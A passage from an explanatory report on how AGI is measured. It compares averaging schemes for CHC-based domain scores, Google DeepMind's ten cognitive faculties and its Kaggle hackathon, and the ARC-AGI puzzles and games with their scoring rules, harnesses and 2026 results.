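(90 + 100 + 100 + 70 + 40 + 0 + 40 + 40 + 60 + 30) / 10 = 57

In this kind of average, a strength in one domain can make up for a weakness in any other, so a system could score 90 percent without being able to store memories.

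The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. One score is zero, so the mean is zero regardless of the other nine. The table shows how each average changes if only GPT-5's storage score rises.

| Storage score | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57 | 0 |
| 1% | 57 | 39 |
| 10% | 58 | 49 |
| 30% | 60 | 54 |

The arithmetic mean barely rises when the system gains an ability it completely lacked. The geometric mean is too sensitive to such a gain, because most of its increase comes from the first percentage point.

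Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise that averages over a whole family of means. For n domains with scores s₁ to sₙ, each member of the family is

AGIₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

The number p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores even more. The coherence-based measure is the average height of the curve between −1 and 1:

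AGI_AUC = ½ ∫ AGIₚ dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

Fourati's values for GPT-5 are 0 at p = −1, 0 at −0.5, 16 at 0, 50 at 0.5 and 58 at 1. The last is 58 instead of 57 because Fourati used an earlier total. Joining the five points with straight lines gives a good approximation of the average height:

(½ × 0 + 0 + 16 + 50 + ½ × 58) / 4 ≈ 24

GPT-5 therefore scores about 24 percent on this measure, and GPT-4 about 7 percent. GPT-5's value at p = 0 is 16 because Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number to keep the calculation from failing. With true zeros, that value would be 0, but GPT-5's score would fall only to about 22 percent.

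Fourati argues that human abilities depend on each other, so a severe weakness in one limits the rest. For example, reasoning needs working memory, and learning needs durable storage. This is a good reason to worry about GPT-5's zero, but it does not show that every domain is essential. A blind mathematician might score close to zero for visual processing, which would bring the geometric mean close to zero too, yet few people would deny that she has general intelligence.

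The stricter averages also depend heavily on the boundaries between domains. Reynolds notes that CHC theory has a single broad ability for long-term storage and retrieval, while Hendrycks and colleagues use two, in line with a newer version of the theory. If we merge the two, GPT-5 scores 20 percent on the combined domain, and its geometric mean across the resulting nine domains rises from 0 to about 54. The arithmetic mean rises only from 57 to 61.

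Fourati also supports the 24 percent figure by noting that GPT-5 scores about 10 to 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult set of visual puzzles, which is closer to 24 than to 58. This is weak evidence because the AGI score and ARC-AGI-2 measure different things, and harder or easier puzzles would have changed how closely the numbers matched.

Hendrycks and colleagues had already warned that their total could mislead. Their example is a system that scores 90 percent overall but zero for storage, and so in effect has amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. This is more useful than choosing any particular average, because GPT-5's ten scores show which abilities are missing, while neither 57 nor 24 does.

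### Are the weights arbitrary?

Reynolds objects that weighting all ten abilities equally is itself a claim that they matter equally. He argues that a slow system can still learn and reason, but one that retains nothing cannot build on its experience. He proposes weighting each ability by how strongly it is related to g in people and whether other abilities depend on it. His example gives 14 percent to reasoning, 13 each to knowledge and mathematics, 12 each to working memory and to reading and writing, 8 each to vision and hearing, 7 each to storage and retrieval, and 6 to speed.

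With these weights, GPT-5's score rises from 57 to about 64 percent, because storage counts for less and the domains in which GPT-5 is strong count for more. This is an odd result, since Reynolds began by objecting that equal weights penalize missing memory too little. Reynolds calls the new weights illustrative and wants evaluators to report both totals.

Other choices change the result much more. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) presents another measure of generality that draws on CHC theory but gives half its weight to sensory and motor ability. A system with full marks in every cognitive domain but none for sensory and motor ability would score 50 percent. CHC theory describes how human abilities are related, but it does not determine how much each should count toward AGI.

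Hendrycks and colleagues agree that other weights could be reasonable, but they chose equal ones to emphasize breadth. Their argument against weights like Reynolds's is that on-the-spot reasoning predicts how people do on other cognitive tests but may not do so for AI systems, so there is no reason to assume it deserves extra weight when scoring them. This is a good argument against taking weights from human data, but it also raises the question of why the domains should come from human data.

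Reynolds also objects to testing a system only once, since an ability may disappear after a delay or when conditions change. He would repeat the tests and calculate how well the new profile correlates with the old one. A high correlation means the system has kept the same relative strengths and weaknesses, but its scores may still have dropped. If they all fell by half, the correlation would still be perfect. He therefore adds separate measures of whether the system retains what it has learned and whether it corrects its own mistakes.

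### Do human abilities fit machines?

CHC theory groups tasks by how people's scores correlate, and the same tasks need not go together in a machine. GPT-5's detailed results suggest that they often do not:

- In working memory, it earned full marks for text, nothing for sound and 1 point out of 4 for images.
- In speed, it earned all its points for reading, writing and arithmetic, and none for the seven other tasks, which include reacting to a signal and moving a pointer.
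- In Raven's puzzles, leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received a description in words than when they saw the picture, according to Khoja and Hiscott. With the description they did better than most people, and with the picture they did worse.

In each case the type of input matters more than the human ability the domain is supposed to measure. GPT-5's working memory was good for text and poor for almost everything else, but its total of 4 out of 10 could suggest a poor memory overall. Dividing the tests into text, images and sound might describe GPT-5 better than several of the ten domains do. Researchers can look for such groupings by applying factor analysis to the models' own scores.

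Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial answer. They use Raven's puzzles to test directly whether a system can find abstract rules, and do not infer its overall intelligence from the result. The other domains can work the same way, as a checklist of things people can do, even if the machine's abilities are organized differently.

Using an existing theory also makes it harder to choose tests to suit the result. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a system cannot pass by doing well on a convenient selection of domains, because psychologists had already settled the structure. Researchers could still adapt the tests or weight the scores to suit the result. The paper also notes that the definition requires a system to cover many domains, but not to cope with new conditions.

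### Do speed and memory matter if tools can replace them?

Someone who only cares about what a system can accomplish may see little reason to test it without its tools. An agent that saves notes to a file and reads them the next day can continue its work even if its weights have not changed. If it does the job as well as a person with a good memory, its score of zero for memory storage has no practical importance. Slow reactions would spoil a telephone conversation, but they matter little in many other tasks, such as proving a theorem.

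Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the substitutes are worse than the abilities they replace. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its total power. Notes and long contexts may be enough for an afternoon's work but not for a job that takes months to learn, where much of what an experienced worker knows is never written down. Khoja and Hiscott make the same point about memory, but they see speed as a smaller problem that companies are already solving.

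This disagreement is partly factual, because it depends on how well agents that keep notes perform over weeks of work, which the ten domains do not measure. It is also about what AGI should mean. Hendrycks and colleagues want to test whether a system has the abilities that people have, so it makes sense to test it without notes. They are not entirely consistent, since they allow web search for questions about current affairs.

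The choice affects GPT-5's total less than one might expect. Without the storage and speed domains, it would have 54 of the remaining 80 points, or about 68 percent. Most of the points it would still lack are for seeing, hearing, holding images and sounds in working memory, and not inventing facts.

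## Google DeepMind's ten faculties and the comparison with a sample of adults

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a list of human abilities. Besides the correlations behind CHC theory, their evidence includes laboratory experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of thought. They identified the processes that this research suggests are important for general intelligence and sorted them into ten faculties. They call the list a starting point, because psychologists still disagree about much of human cognition and some of it may not matter for machines.

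The list covers what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. An agent that saves notes and reads them the next day could therefore get credit for memory, though Hendrycks and colleagues would not give it that credit.

### The ten faculties

Eight of the faculties are basic. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composite, meaning they combine several basic ones. Each task in the table is an illustration based on one of the narrower abilities that Burnell and colleagues list under the faculty.

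| Faculty | Definition | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in and processing information from the senses | How many people are talking at once in this recording? |
| Generation | Producing text, speech, movements or computer actions | Read a sentence aloud in an angry voice. |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters | Press a key at every X in a half-hour stream of letters. |
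| Learning | Gaining knowledge or skill from experience, study or instruction | Work out the grammar of an invented language from 20 translated sentences. |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time | Remember to buy milk on reaching the store. |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | All the keys are brass, and this object is not. Is it one of the keys? |
| Metacognition | Knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking | Say how likely each of your answers is to be right. |
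| Executive functions | Planning, holding back habitual responses and switching between ideas | Plan a week of shifts around everyone's days off. |
| Problem solving (composite) | Finding effective solutions to problems in a particular area | Will this sofa fit around the turn in the staircase? |
| Social cognition (composite) | Interpreting social information and responding appropriately | Ann moved Ben's keys while he was out. Where will he look first? |

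The memory faculty includes the ability to forget, because outdated information gets in the way of retrieval. Social cognition includes persuasion and deception, though Burnell and colleagues note that both could be harmful.

### From test results to a profile

The protocol for measuring a system has three stages:

1. Evaluators give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions.
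3. For each faculty, evaluators calculate the percentage of people whom the system outperforms. The ten percentages make up its cognitive profile.

Each task should isolate one faculty, and the questions should stay private to prevent contamination. The tasks for each faculty should vary in format, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower both human and machine scores. Burnell and colleagues want an independent third party to audit the tasks and the results. An audit is especially important because Google DeepMind would otherwise be grading its own models and its competitors' on a scale it designed.

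To get one score per faculty, evaluators could average the task scores or use item response theory, a more sophisticated family of statistical models that estimate each task's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together. Either way, the score is uncertain because the tasks may be badly written, too similar or unrelated to the intended faculty, and a model may perform very differently when it repeats the same task. Google DeepMind later built Humanity's First Exam to test for this inconsistency. It also opened a three-week contest with the competition platform Kaggle, offering $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still get wrong (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

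The size of the human sample adds further uncertainty. If a system outperforms 55 of 100 people, the standard error of that percentage is

√(0.55 × 0.45 / 100) ≈ 5 percentage points

so the system could easily be below the median of the population. With 1,000 people the standard error falls to about 1.6 points, but the top 1 percent of the sample is still only ten people.

Burnell and colleagues describe the profiles of three hypothetical systems. The first scores below the human median on at least one faculty and would probably struggle with some real tasks. The second scores above the median on all ten faculties, and the third reaches the 99th percentile on all ten. Even the third would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample of people includes the full range of human ability.

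If people's scores follow a normal distribution and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, only 1/(10 + 1) of people, or about 9 percent, are above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, the share would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 percent. By symmetry, the same shares of people are below the median on all ten. A system just above every median would therefore outperform only about 9 percent of people on all ten faculties at once, even with correlations of 0.5. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above all ten medians matches at least half the sample, which is true of each faculty separately but not of all ten together.

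### Ordinary adults or experts

The representative sample includes only adults with at least an upper secondary education, because many abilities that real tasks require develop fully only in adulthood and with schooling. Burnell and colleagues do not specify a country. The share of adults excluded by the schooling requirement varies widely between countries, so the same system could be above the median in one national sample and below it in another.

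The invented scores below, out of 100, show how much depends on this choice.

| Task (invented scores) | System | Median adult in the sample | Median expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning shifts | 68 | 52 | 81 (professional schedulers) |
| Judging arguments | 74 | 60 | 88 (logicians) |
| Settling a dispute | 63 | 58 | 79 (mediators) |

The system performs better than ordinary adults and worse than experts on every task. Whether it is above or below the human level therefore depends on the comparison group, which is unclear from the term "human-level" alone.

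Epoch AI, for example, has models play the board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly to see whether they learn from experience. In early experiments, scores stayed roughly flat and well below those of an expert human. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, the leading models have scored above the median human on average, and they occasionally play as well as the best people. A high average doesn't show that a model is learning, because it could have played well from the first game. Scores that rise with practice would be evidence of learning.

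### The Kaggle hackathon

Good tests already existed for some faculties, such as perception and problem solving, but many were public, and other faculties had few tests. Google DeepMind and Kaggle therefore held a hackathon from March 17 to April 16, 2026, and invited the public to design new tests. The five tracks were learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, which Burnell and colleagues chose because they had the largest gaps in evaluation. Prizes totaled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries in every track and $25,000 for each of the four best overall.

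Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games, was one of the winners in the executive functions track. One of its two designers describes it in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In the farm games, a player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them. The goal changes partway through, so the player may have to abandon a plan. In one game, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku had spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It called this a critical mistake, but then wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building.

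The battle games hide which creatures are strong against which, so the player has to find out by fighting. The open-weight model Qwen3-30B found an ideal match on its third turn but kept testing worse ones until about turn 13. By then the game had reversed the creatures' strengths, and the model did not explore again.

All five people who tried the battle games found them trivial. This is evidence that the games are not unreasonably hard, but five people are far too few for a human baseline. Even if only 55 percent of adults could win, all five people in a group that size would win about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). ARC Prize, whose puzzles are also meant to be easy for people, had 2 to 10 people attempt each task in its second set, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

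The same designer also considered measuring metacognition through bets, because a model's stated confidence may have no effect on what it does. Suppose a model wins $1 for a right answer, loses $3 for a wrong one and gets nothing if it abstains. If it thinks its chance of being right is p, answering is worthwhile only when

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 > 0

which means that p must be above 0.75. By varying the stakes, an evaluator can narrow down the model's confidence without asking for it. The method assumes that the model is indifferent to risk, and that may be false. Kang and Aaron (2026), in *Agentic Evaluations at Scale*, report that some newer models play poker worse than older ones because they are more risk-averse. A cautious model would abstain even when fairly confident, so its bets would make it look less sure than it is.

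GAUGE, by Eros GenAI, was also about uncertainty. It won one of the $25,000 prizes, according to nocode.tech's opinion piece *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, which also reports that users of the forum Hacker News accused another winner of submitting AI-generated work. A benchmark written by AI could still be a good test, but the accusation makes the judging important. Kang and Aaron, who work at Kaggle, say that judging creativity still requires human experts, who do not easily agree.

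Some entrants published scores. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes an entry that tests planning through employee shift schedules with 105 to 3,360 slots. A conventional program calculates the best possible schedule, and the model gets a score from 0 to 100 for how close its own schedule comes to that. The leading models of early 2026 did much worse as the schedules grew.

| Model | Small | Medium | Large |
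|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.9 | 73.9 | 39.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 |

Claude Opus 4.6 came last of these four on medium schedules but second on large ones, so even within one narrow task the ranking depends on the size of the problem. The scores compare models with a perfect schedule rather than with people. Most adults would presumably do badly at filling 3,360 slots by hand, so a score of 31 could be well above the human median.

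On the metacognition track, *Prajna-Bench* (2026) gave seven models 100 items each, and the best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.58 out of 1. Such tests may not measure metacognition as a whole. In *The Metacognitive Probe*, Oliveira (2026) offers five tests of how well models' confidence matches their accuracy, but states that they are not a validated scale of metacognition.

### How the profile differs from the CHC-based one

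Four of the ten faculties (attention, metacognition, executive functions and social cognition) have no domain of their own in the list that Hendrycks and colleagues based on CHC theory. The generation faculty includes control of a body, which Hendrycks and colleagues left out. Their list has separate domains for speed, mathematics, and reading and writing. Burnell and colleagues divide mathematics between reasoning and problem solving and put reading comprehension under perception. They don't make speed a separate faculty because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they want evaluators to measure it across all the faculties.

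The two lists divide memory differently, and this difference would change a system's profile more than any other. The CHC-based list has separate domains for general knowledge, working memory, memory storage and memory retrieval, which together make up 40 of its 100 points. Burnell and colleagues put knowledge and long-term memory in a single faculty, and working memory under executive functions. A system might outperform 98 percent of people on world knowledge but only 2 percent on remembering last week's events. Averaging the two gives 50, which would make its memory look ordinary. A profile of ten faculties could therefore hide a gap like GPT-5's zero for storage, unless evaluators also reported the narrower abilities.

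Without a total score, evaluators don't have to weight the faculties by how much each counts toward AGI, but they still have to weight the tasks within each faculty.

Some errors would also count against different abilities under the ten faculties. When GPT-5 invented facts, it lost points for retrieval. The same errors could now count against memory, because the model failed to recall the fact, or against metacognition, because it failed to detect that it lacked the fact.

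### Whether the faculties can be separated

The protocol depends on tasks that isolate one faculty, and for some faculties there may be no such tasks. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that learning and memory may be difficult to separate, and that psychologists often count control of attention, and sometimes control of one's own thinking, as executive functions. The boundaries between faculties also need not be the same in a language model as in people. In people, brain damage can provide evidence for a boundary. For example, some patients with amnesia still learn new skills, which suggests that learning a skill and learning a fact are partly separate.

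A model that fills in a 3,360-slot shift schedule badly may be poor at planning, but it may also have lost track of the rules or made mistakes in writing out such a long answer, which would be failures of attention, working memory or generation. One way to check whether the faculties are useful categories is to give many models several tests of each. If the models' scores on two planning tests correlate no more strongly than their scores on a planning test and a memory test, then planning is not a useful category for those models.

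Overlap between the faculties is a smaller problem for comparing a system with people than for diagnosing its failures. If a system outperforms 80 percent of adults at scheduling, that result stands whatever faculties the task uses. But Burnell and colleagues also want the profile to explain why a system fails, which requires the faculties to be distinct. Turn Bench's designer doubts that the faculties carry over from humans to machines. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, he accepts that human and machine intelligence roughly correspond when seen from outside, but thinks the correspondence breaks down in how each works.

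Tools can also change what a task measures. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, but a system that looks up a historical date shows that it can search, not that it remembers. Giving the human participants a search engine makes the comparison fair, but the task still does not measure memory. The software around a model can also change the result unintentionally. Kang and Aaron recount that an AI company objected to its score on a Kaggle benchmark and got a much better one by rerunning the test with compaction, which condenses earlier material to free up space in the context window. Kaggle had not turned on compaction for any model.

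The list also leaves out abilities that people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers, and a system's tendencies, such as how readily it takes risks and how well it is aligned with human values. No one has established how much a weakness in each faculty affects practical work. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system that cannot plan will struggle with long tasks, but they say researchers still need to demonstrate such links. Decades of research connect people's test results with their success at work. Little comparable evidence exists for AI, so Burnell and colleagues insist that anyone deploying a system also test it on the actual job.

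## ARC-AGI: learning unfamiliar puzzles and games

Learning is one of the ten faculties on Google DeepMind's list, but the AI researcher François Chollet sees it as nearly the whole of intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills. Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests people and AI systems on tasks meant to be new to both. ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. The foundation's first two benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of grid puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of games.

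### Why the tasks have to be new

Chollet separates skill from intelligence because developers can give a program skill by building in expert knowledge or having it practice extensively. A chess program made either way may beat every human player and still be unable to learn checkers. A fair comparison must therefore account for a system's priors (the knowledge it starts with) and its experience (how much it has practiced). If two systems have the same priors and the same amount of practice, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent.

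The definition also covers how far a new situation differs from the practice. Chollet calls this generalization difficulty:

GD = H(S | T) / H(S)

Here T is the shortest program that does as well as possible during practice, and S is the shortest program that does well enough in the new situations. H(S) is the length of S, and H(S | T) is the length of the shortest program that turns T into S. If S is 1,000 bits long and the shortest program that turns T into S is 300 bits long, the difficulty is 0.3. No general method can calculate H, so the formula is more useful for thinking about tests than for scoring them.

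Developers who know the tasks in advance can give the system the knowledge or practice it lacks. Chollet therefore wants tasks that are new to both the developers and the system. He also wants tasks that require no language or schooling, because people would otherwise bring knowledge that the machine might lack. The tasks should rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, which people seem to be born with. It includes the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals, and a basic sense of number and geometry.

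Chollet does not claim that his definition is the only valid one. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, one speaker doubts that intelligence is only efficient learning but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. This weaker claim is enough to justify the benchmarks. Most adults can learn an unfamiliar game, so a system that couldn't would lack a human ability, however intelligence is defined.

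### The grid puzzles

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of colored grids, up to 30 cells on a side. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The test-taker has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid.

In a made-up example, each of three input grids shows several gray shapes on a black background. In each output grid, the largest shape is red and everything else is unchanged. The test grid has different shapes in different places, and the solver must turn the largest one red. A puzzle in the style of ARC-AGI-2 would combine several rules. For example, the largest shape might take its color from a small square in the corner and turn upside down if it has a hole. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first set and about 300 seconds for one from the second, according to the foundation's technical report,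 *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

In 2020 the best program solved about 20 percent of the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did poorly until reasoning models arrived in late 2024. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* cites an independent study in which 1,729 crowd workers averaged 64 percent on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

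Some of the models' gains probably came from practice. A program can check the answers to grid puzzles, so a developer can have a model write millions of similar ones, solve them and train on the successful attempts. The foundation suspects that this happened, by accident or on purpose. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, when given a grid of numbers, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC puzzles use those colors for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither the colors nor ARC.

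### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, has 135 games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colors and learns which actions are available: at most five keys, an undo key and clicking on a cell. Nothing happens between the player's moves, so quick reactions don't help. The instructions don't explain the rules or what counts as winning.

In the game cd82, the screen shows a container and, at the top left, a small pattern. One key rotates the container and another dips it into paint. The player has to discover what the keys do, realize that the pattern is the target, and work out that the container's orientation determines where the paint goes. The game has six levels, and the later ones build on what the player has learned.

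Eight of the 11 people who tried cd82, a game in ARC-AGI-3, finished it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored zero on it in the spring of 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model had discovered how to rotate and how to paint by its sixth move, but never combined the two.

The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It kept the other 110 private and made them harder, with mostly different mechanics, so that practicing on the public games would help less. It uses 55 of the private games to test commercial models and the other 55 for its annual competition.

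### The scoring rule

The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives this rule for each level that the system completes:

level score = (human baseline actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. If five people completed it in 14, 18, 20, 31 and 45 actions, the baseline is 20. A system that takes 40 actions scores (20/40)², or 25 percent.

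| AI actions (baseline 20) | Level score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 115% (the maximum) |
| 20 | 100% |
| 25 | 64% |
| 40 | 25% |
| 100 | 4% |

Squaring the ratio penalizes systems that try everything until something works. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can think for any length of time before each move.

Later levels count more. In a game with six levels, the weights run from 1 to 6 and add up to 21, so a system that plays the first level perfectly and then gets stuck scores at most 1/21, or about 5 percent, for that game. The final score is the average of all the game scores, each capped at 100 percent.

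### The people behind the baseline

The foundation tested about 500 members of the public at a center in San Francisco. Each session lasted 90 minutes and paid $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game solved. Participants had one attempt at each game. On the forum Hacker News, François Chollet wrote that many of them were unemployed or underemployed, and contrasted them with the PhD-level experts tested for other benchmarks.

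The foundation often states that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, meaning that at least two people out of about ten finished each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42 percent. The private games are harder. The baseline for each level leaves out everyone who failed to complete it. A randomly chosen participant would therefore score well below 100 percent on average.

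A LessWrong user, momom2, objected that the foundation had chosen its metric to guarantee high human scores and that the cap hides superhuman ones. This is a fair criticism of the foundation's launch comparison of "100 percent" for people with "below 1 percent" for AI. But a large gap would have remained under almost any scoring rule, because people finished nearly half of the public games they tried, while the models of the time seldom got past the first levels. The strict baseline also makes the later AI scores more impressive, since a system has to match people who succeeded.

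### From below 1 percent to nearly 100

Scores on the private test games rose from near zero to near the maximum within six months. The table combines ARC Prize's figures with those in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). ARC Prize now tests models with two harnesses, Standard and Provider Adapter.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | |
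| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In the spring, the foundation had studied 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to find out why they scored so low. The most common problem was that a model noticed what an action did but could not figure out how the whole game worked, as happened with Opus in cd82. The models also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris, Frogger or Pong, and wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply.

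A model could solve a level with a wrong explanation of how the game worked. Opus finished the first level of the game ka59 in 37 actions under the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and Opus never recovered from its mistake. GPT-5.5 more often produced the right explanation but did not settle on it. The two models' low scores therefore had somewhat different causes.

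### What the two harnesses do

Under the Standard harness, a turn goes as follows:

1. The model receives the current screen along with its earlier actions and replies.
2. It reasons privately, then replies with an action and any notes it wants to keep.
3. The harness carries out the action and saves the reply, but the private reasoning is lost.

At the next turn, the model can see what it did but not why, unless it wrote down its reasons. The version used in July also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

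The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer offers to all its customers. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. When the history becomes too long, the adapter compacts it instead of deleting the oldest messages.

OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing problems in mathematics, did so badly at simple games. It reran the public games with two settings turned on, preserved reasoning and compaction, and published the results on July 29 in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced a sixth as much output, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of the game cd82 with the two settings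 on, whereas no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports the same effect at every level of reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
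| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than it did without the adapter at maximum effort. Under the Standard harness, it oddly scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model that cannot think privately does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps.

### Which harness is the fair test

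ARC Prize defends the Standard harness on the grounds that it puts every model in the same position. Models are told in the prompt that their whole reply will carry over to the next turn, so a capable system could write down everything it needs. The foundation believes a future AGI should be able to win under these conditions.

It also worries that a model will get credit for the ingenuity of the people who built its harness. When a team at Duke University designed a harness around a few of the public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. In July it reached 99 percent on the public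 games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3 percent on the same games under the official harness. Part of the 99 percent came from reruns, because Zeng and Wang's team used the stronger model to replay any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result.

The Provider Adapter contains no strategy for ARC-AGI-3, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 99.9 percent with it on games that were not public. The adapter is also closer to how customers use the model and, more importantly, to the conditions of the human test, since participants could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. It is therefore fairer for comparing AI with people, while the Standard harness is more useful for comparing models with each other, although it partly measures how well they take notes. The choice can reverse a ranking. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 was ahead of Astra under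 the Standard harness but behind it with the adapter.

Mixing the two makes progress look larger than it was. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. The like-for-like figure for Astra is 62.7 percent. But TNW's headline overstates the harness's role. With much the same two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3 percent on the easier public games, so most of the difference between that score and 99.9 percent must come from the model.

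ARC Prize now publishes both results for each model.

### Fewer actions than people

At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and on average 51.7 percent fewer per level. The foundation found that once a leading model has worked out how a game functions, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected people to keep an advantage in efficiency even after AI systems learned to finish the games, because it thought the systems would need more exploration.

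Astra's notes suggest that it does this by reducing each game to a compact code of its own. The code recorded where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. Three steps of one plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 were the colors of two mechanisms.

The comparison favors Astra in two ways. A person may press a key to see what happens, which counts as an action, while a model can consider many possibilities in its reasoning without taking any. The participants also earned their bonus for solving games, regardless of how many moves they used, and had about 20 minutes for each game. Some might have used fewer moves if they had been rewarded for it. That probably doesn't explain why Astra used half as many actions on average, but nobody has run the test with people who were paid to save moves.

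People are still far cheaper than Astra. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while the human participants cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### The 2026 competition

The foundation's annual competition instead tests how well a small, open system can do. Entries run without internet access on limited hardware, so they can't use the leading commercial models, and winners must publish their code.

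In the 2025 competition, the best entry solved 24 percent of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Faisal reports that four teams passed the grand prize threshold of 85 percent in the results of December 4, 2026. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 percent. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56 percent, but the $700,000 grand prize for that track remains unclaimed.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 percent on ARC-AGI-3 on the competition's public leaderboards. It used an open-weight Chinese model, compressed to fit the hardware. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the agent tested its ideas in short bursts of actions. It saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful code in files, which it could still read after its context window filled up. The ARC-AGI-3 run used a single graphics card for nine hours.

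Such entries show that playing these games well no longer requires a very large model. They are weaker evidence of breadth than Astra's score, because their designers built them for ARC puzzles and games. Chollet's definition is meant to exclude this kind of help from people who know what sort of test is coming.

### What a perfect score shows

The near-perfect scores are strong evidence that leading models can now explore an unfamiliar situation, infer its rules and goal, and act on them at least as efficiently as ordinary people. A year earlier, many researchers would have said AI lacked this ability. But the evidence comes from small worlds with fixed rules and a definite way to win, and ARC Prize notes that the real world is more complex and open-ended.

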